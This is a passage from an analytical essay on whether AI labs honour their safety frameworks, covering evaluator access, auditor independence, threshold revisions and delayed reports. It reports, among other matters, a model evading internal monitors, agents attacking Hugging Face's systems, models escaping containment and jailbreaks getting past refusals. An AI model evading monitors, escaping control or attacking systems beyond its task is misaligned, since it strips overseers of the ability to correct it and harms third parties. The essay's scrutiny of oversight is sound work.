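Both companies have legitimate secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and that information on computing and training is commercially sensitive. A report that described exactly how biologists got past the failed filter would help an attacker do the same. This is a good reason to give a company time to fix a flaw before publication, which is one of OpenAI's principles for outside assessments. The principle would be safer with a deadline, because without one a company could keep a finding private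 until after its launch.

Reviewers who work with rival companies could also pass information between them. METR now has inside access at both companies, so its staff could learn a training method at one and let it influence a conversation at the other, even unintentionally. Security screening, company equipment and on-site work reduce this risk.

These reasons justify limits on publication better than limits on access. If the company trusts someone with a model's raw reasoning, it could probably also let them read engineers' messages about that model. OpenAI could fairly answer that Slack also contains legal advice and personal matters, and that staff might write less candidly if outsiders were reading. It could exclude the legal and personal channels and open the ones about training and safety tests. Von Arx wants more conversation with employees because they "help you find your blind spots".

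The shortage of reviewers is harder to fix. When Anthropic wrote its rules for external review, it called the practice an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures existed for it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed that assessors need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. The AI Evaluator Forum has made a start on standards with AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that Transluce will use to describe the conditions of its work.

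### Who the reviewers depend on

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded assessors to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. A bank that threw out its supervisors would be breaking the law, whereas Anthropic would be breaking a promise, as it did when it dropped its commitment to pause.

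A reviewer without legal power can still put pressure on a company that shuts it out. If Anthropic ended METR's access, for example, METR could announce it, and investors and regulators would want to know why. A less visible risk is that a reviewer's contract expires. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce must publish its first findings while it is still negotiating for better access.

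Gyges also doubts that METR is independent, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's conflict rules for reviewers cover relatives, partners and housemates, but not friends or people who share an office. METR also has older links to both companies, through its advice on Anthropic's first policy and through Paul Christiano, now a director of OpenAI's nonprofit. METR has still criticised Anthropic's reports. Reviewers who understand this technology and have no such ties would be hard to find, so disclosing ties and using more than one reviewer would probably work better than a strict ban.

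Financial auditing has shown that reviewers are more lenient when the people they check choose and pay them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. It approved accounts that concealed large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded in 2002 by making a committee of independent directors, instead of management, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing a listed company's auditor. It also banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

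Enron is a single case, and its auditors might have failed for other reasons. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides stronger evidence from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the effect came from the change in payment alone.

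Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture resembles the system that the researchers replaced. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although the company says the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not yet exist for this purpose. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

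Accenture does not need Anthropic's fees. Even if all of Anthropic's first billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. The other relationship is more worrying because Accenture helps businesses adopt AI. A report that alarmed customers about Claude could hurt Accenture's sales, and a falling-out with Anthropic could disrupt the work of Accenture's engineers.

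Anthropic could reduce this problem without a government fund. The LTBT already has the right to approve reviewers of Risk Reports, and the board could extend that right to embedded assessors and let the trustees decide whether to renew the assessors' contracts. OpenAI could do the same through the SSC, which already hears Transluce's complaints. The companies would still be paying, but the managers who wanted a launch would no longer decide whether to rehire an assessor who criticised it.

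## What a company's conduct shows about whether it follows its framework

Few people will ever have METR's access to Anthropic, so investors, regulators, journalists and most researchers have to judge a company by what it does in public, such as when it delays a model, how it rewrites a rule and whether its reports appear on time. Companies control much of this evidence, but a month's delay is harder to fake than a written statement about caution.

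### Rules that organisations adopt for show

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) why some rules exist mainly on paper. Organisations need the approval of governments, investors and the public, and can win it by adopting the procedures people expect of a responsible organisation. If those procedures get in the way of daily work, managers can separate the two, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. The rule stays in the handbook, staff carry on as before, and nobody inspects closely enough to notice. This can happen without anyone lying, because managers may believe in the rule and assume someone else is applying it.

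After a 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the American chemical industry's trade association required its members to adopt safety and environmental codes called Responsible Care. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) studied plants between 1988 and 2001, before the programme required outside certification. Plants whose owners had joined raised their pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% relative to similar plants whose owners had not. This was not an experiment, so unmeasured differences between the companies could explain part of the gap, but the results show that membership did not guarantee cleaner plants.

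AI companies are open to the same temptation, since governments have asked them for safety frameworks and following one strictly can delay a product. Six questions help to tell a working framework from a ceremonial one:

- Has the framework changed a decision at a real cost?
- Do the rules loosen when they begin to bind?
- Does the company record its exceptions?
- Has it assigned people and money to the work?
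- Does it meet its deadlines?
- Does it disclose breaches before outsiders find them?

### Costly decisions

The best evidence of whether OpenAI follows its framework is its handling of the Astra model. On 6 August 2026, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyberattack abilities, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the announcement.

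Not all of this can be credited to the framework. OpenAI links the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face attack, and it would probably have tightened security after that attack even without a framework. The threshold's effect is clearer in the measures OpenAI applied specifically to Astra, such as monitoring every use of the model with software. Even so, OpenAI paused only part of the work the framework required it to halt.

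The protections were substantial. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got through, though OpenAI adds separate filters on top of the model's own refusals. OpenAI also built a test, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could attack nearby systems instead of solving its task. With its usual safeguards off, Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

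On release day, however, OpenAI disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI relied on monitoring as one of its protections for the release. The company explained that these findings came largely from tests in which staff told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often overall. That explanation is fair, but OpenAI still launched Astra with this weakness. The evidence suggests that the framework changed when and how OpenAI released Astra, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the framework could have kept Astra off the market.

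Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from most customers shows more about its caution than about whether it follows its framework, because the company's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. A better example of following the framework is from May 2025, when Anthropic could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for biological weapons. It applied the stronger safeguards anyway, including filters that were still expensive to run.

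### Rules that change as they begin to bind

Anthropic narrowed the accompanying security standard eight days before it introduced those safeguards. Until 14 May 2025, the standard had expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that someone seeking a weapon was more likely to use a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's protections on almost any request, than to steal the weights. It added that few employees could carry out such a theft.

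This reasoning is plausible, but it did not depend on the new model, so Anthropic could have made the same argument months earlier. The timing suggests that the company compared its defences with its standard shortly before launch and changed the standard where the two did not match. The company still introduced real protections, so the framework was not a sham, but anyone who had relied on the earlier text would have expected more protection.

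The threshold for automated AI research is a harder case. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming more difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The company rewrote its whole policy two weeks later, then revised this threshold in April and again in July.

The February wording referred to AI doubling the rate of progress, which could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the rate at which AI's overall abilities grow. In April Anthropic chose the second meaning, which is much harder to satisfy. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would mean making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Researchers who worked twice as fast might fall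 far short of that, because they would still have to wait for chips and experiments.

Anthropic says it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, and that this has proved difficult to define. That is believable, since nobody has had to measure this before. People also tend to find the flaws in a definition when they first try to apply it, so an honest company would often revise a threshold just as its models approached it, which is also when an evasive company would revise it.

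One revision is only weak evidence of evasion, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is as likely to be learning as evading, and expects 40% of honest companies and 80% of evasive ones to revise a threshold at this stage. One revision raises the probability of evasion from 50% to 67%. Three would raise it to 89%, but only if each were independent evidence, and repeated edits to one paragraph are not independent.

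Other facts could separate the two explanations more sharply.

| Evidence | Suggests learning | Suggests evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The company changes the rule before it has the new model's results | It changes the rule after a result close to or over the old threshold |
| Results | It publishes how its models do under the old and new definitions | It reports only the new one |
| Direction | Some revisions make the rules stricter | Nearly all make them easier to satisfy |
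| Protections | Stronger protections stay in place whatever the definition | The company delays or removes them |
| Origin | Safety staff or outside reviewers found the flaw | Managers responsible for the launch asked for the change |

On this evidence, Anthropic's record is mixed. Both revisions made the threshold harder to cross on the main point in dispute, and they came after the company had said it was difficult to rule out that its models had crossed it. But Anthropic had also promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published its reasons for each change. Honest difficulty seems somewhat more likely than not to explain the revisions. Anthropic could do a lot to settle the question by asking METR, which already has inside access, to judge whether any of its models would have crossed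 the threshold as worded in February.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the recording of exceptions

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without the framework's safeguards against misalignment.

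OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it was High in cybersecurity "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without direction. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such ability in tests, and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report.

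The text of the framework mostly supports the critics. In the table of rules, OpenAI uses the words "in conjunction with" to describe the risk, but the neighbouring list of safeguards requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment without mentioning autonomy. Elsewhere the framework calls for a safeguards report on misalignment whenever a model is High in any of its main categories, and it suggests the model's inability to act autonomously as a possible argument for that report. OpenAI could therefore have made its argument in a safeguards report, but instead used it as a reason why the safeguards did not apply.

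The argument also rested on uncertain evidence. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on approximate ones. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on tests of how well AI completes tasks on its own.

OpenAI published its interpretation at launch, which counts against the idea that it was hiding a breach. But it announced the exception and the release together, so nobody outside the company could object before the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, noted that SB 53 requires little, since a company may change its plan whenever it likes as long as it follows the current one and is honest about it. OpenAI could therefore have amended the sentence before the launch. The allegation remains unproven, and California's attorney general would neither confirm nor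 deny an investigation.

OpenAI left the disputed rule out of the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published for regulators three months later. OpenAI says its voluntary framework goes beyond the law, which may fully explain the omission. But adding the rule, or saying why it was left out, would dispel any suspicion that the company wanted to avoid enforcement.

Anthropic has a cleaner record of writing down its exceptions. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under its policy and reported four shortfalls:

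- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced some tests of autonomy without updating the policy that named them.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.
- The tests in one area could not establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy required.

Anthropic judged that none of these had posed more than a minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that rushed tests were worse, and dropped the fixed margin, saying that nobody could yet predict one with confidence. The longer interval is easy to accept, but dropping the margin matters more. Anthropic seems to have learned something true about its methods, yet the public lost an early warning and got nothing equally precise in return.

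### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed protections against them. The newspaper dated the change to the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI described it as streamlining before a share sale, according to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). Nobody appeared to have lost their job.

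OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and explained that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its article. The two accounts largely match on who does the work but differ on whether those people still form a team.

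The arrangement could be an improvement, since experts in each field would work closer to the people building the models. It could also leave nobody below the head of safety responsible for noticing when a weakness in one area makes another more dangerous. Within about a week of the reported change, OpenAI's staff had flagged Astra as possibly Critical, which is evidence that its testing for cyberattacks still worked. To learn whether the reorganisation weakened anything, outsiders would need to know the staff numbers and computing budget before and after it, and who now combines the separate findings for the Safety Advisory Group.

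OpenAI's spending on monitoring is stronger evidence of whether it follows its framework than its organisation chart is. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work to its new secure systems first, while much other work on Astra waited. If it cared only about appearances, it would probably have moved product work first.

### Deadlines at OpenAI and Anthropic

Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's April 2025 framework promises a review "for continued sufficiency at least once a year." Sixteen months later, OpenAI had not published a new version. This alone does not prove that it missed the deadline, since a review need not lead to a revision. But the framework still described a corporate structure that OpenAI had replaced in October 2025, so either OpenAI did not review it by April 2026 or the review was not very thorough.

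The delay over Critical models was more serious, because OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model. On 18 August 2026 it was still "in the process of rewriting" the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said recent progress called for a broader approach, with protections throughout training and not only before release. Not For Private Gain replies that the company was improvising its safeguards for Astra when it needed them.

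Both descriptions fit the record. OpenAI neglected the document but took the danger seriously once it arrived. In decoupling, practice lags behind an impressive document, whereas in August OpenAI's practice moved ahead of its text. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI posted on 18 November, sets out protections for research, internal deployment and release. The revised framework will be a better test than any post. If it keeps the duty to halt development of a Critical model, or replaces it with a condition that outsiders can check, OpenAI will appear to have learned from the experience. If the duty disappears, OpenAI will have dropped its strictest rule after the first model that triggered it.

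Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates, and records the outcome of each. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic says falling short of these goals would "reflect poorly" on the company. Mowshowitz is less impressed because Anthropic calls them public goals rather than commitments. The table shows the main results that Anthropic (2026) had recorded by 19 October.

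| Goal | Result | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Study how keeping user data longer could improve safeguards | Finished in March; no follow-up goal | A major project was already under way, and a public deadline would not help |
| Complete the first phase of two ambitious security projects | Moved from 15 May to 30 September; "broadly achieved" by 19 October | Staff were needed for wider security improvements |
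| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | Met in July | Its Advanced AI Framework served the purpose |
| Find more serious flaws in its safeguards than paid outside attackers do | Met before the target of January 2027 | An automated system did at least as well as the best human in all 24 comparisons |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave | Partly met, then retired | It is reconsidering which alignment goals work best |

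Postponing the security projects looks more like a change of priorities than an excuse. In May Anthropic doubted that isolated computer networks would be practical within a year or two. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some systems in isolation soon. But it had put little effort into the matching physical security, so the word "broadly" in its verdict is a real qualification.

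The retired alignment goal is more troubling. Anthropic had checked a sample of its training data against the Constitution, found nothing that its other reviews had missed, and stopped doing this routinely. It also admitted that it had challenged its own arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended. The result of the data check may mean that the data are clean or that the check is too weak. Anthropic could find out by planting known violations in the data and counting how many the check catches.

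The timing also matters, because Anthropic thinks its models could fully automate top-level research as soon as early 2027, and it lists alignment audits among the protections it expects to have by then. It still promises those audits in its policy and reports alignment results for its models, but it has given up a public target in the area where outsiders most need one. Overall, the roadmap suggests that Anthropic follows its framework in substance, mainly because it publishes failures that nobody else could have discovered. Two more deadlines fall soon, for a proposal on embedded evaluators on 15 December 2026 and one on the pace of AI development a month later.

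### Late safety reports at Google DeepMind and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short one 22 days later and a fuller account of its tests for dangerous abilities on 28 April. Tulsee Doshi, who led the product, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available.

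The label did little to limit the risk, because ordinary users could already use the model. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. Judging by the fuller report, Google had probably done serious testing, and its failure seems to have been publishing late. Dated test records would show whether staff had finished testing before the launch.

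xAI's case is worse. In February 2025 it published a draft framework and promised a revised version within three months. The deadline passed in May without a public explanation. On 9 July the company released Grok 4, then its most capable model, and its safety adviser Dan Hendrycks said that it had tested the model for dangerous abilities. It published neither the results nor the final framework until 20 August, six weeks after the launch. The testing may well have been real. But xAI launched its best model while its framework was still an overdue draft, which suggests that the framework had little influence on the decision.

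### Disclosure and public benefit reports

OpenAI fails the last test on its most serious incident, because Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI did better afterwards, identifying itself within a day of finding the link. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules, so the disclosure was voluntary. But Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the police and might eventually have traced it to OpenAI. The August announcement about Astra is better evidence of candour, because no outsider could have known the test results.

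Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes by their own models days after OpenAI did. They may have found these cases only because OpenAI's announcement prompted them to look, or they may have known for months and waited until the news would do less damage. The dates when their staff first noticed the escapes would distinguish between these explanations.

Annual reports could put such facts on the record regularly. Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but not to publish the report. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require a public report every year, with the first due about a year after the restructuring of October 2025. Not For Private Gain calls for this report to fill the gaps in what is known about the SSC. It also calls for the report to explain how OpenAI would carry out its charter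 pledge to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Describing who would make that decision, and on what evidence, would be harder to do just for show than repeating the pledge.

Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report comes with commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees see the unredacted roadmap. Their commentary deserves the most weight where they report a missed goal, a disagreement or a request that managers refused. Their praise is weaker evidence because they depend on Anthropic's staff for most of what they know.
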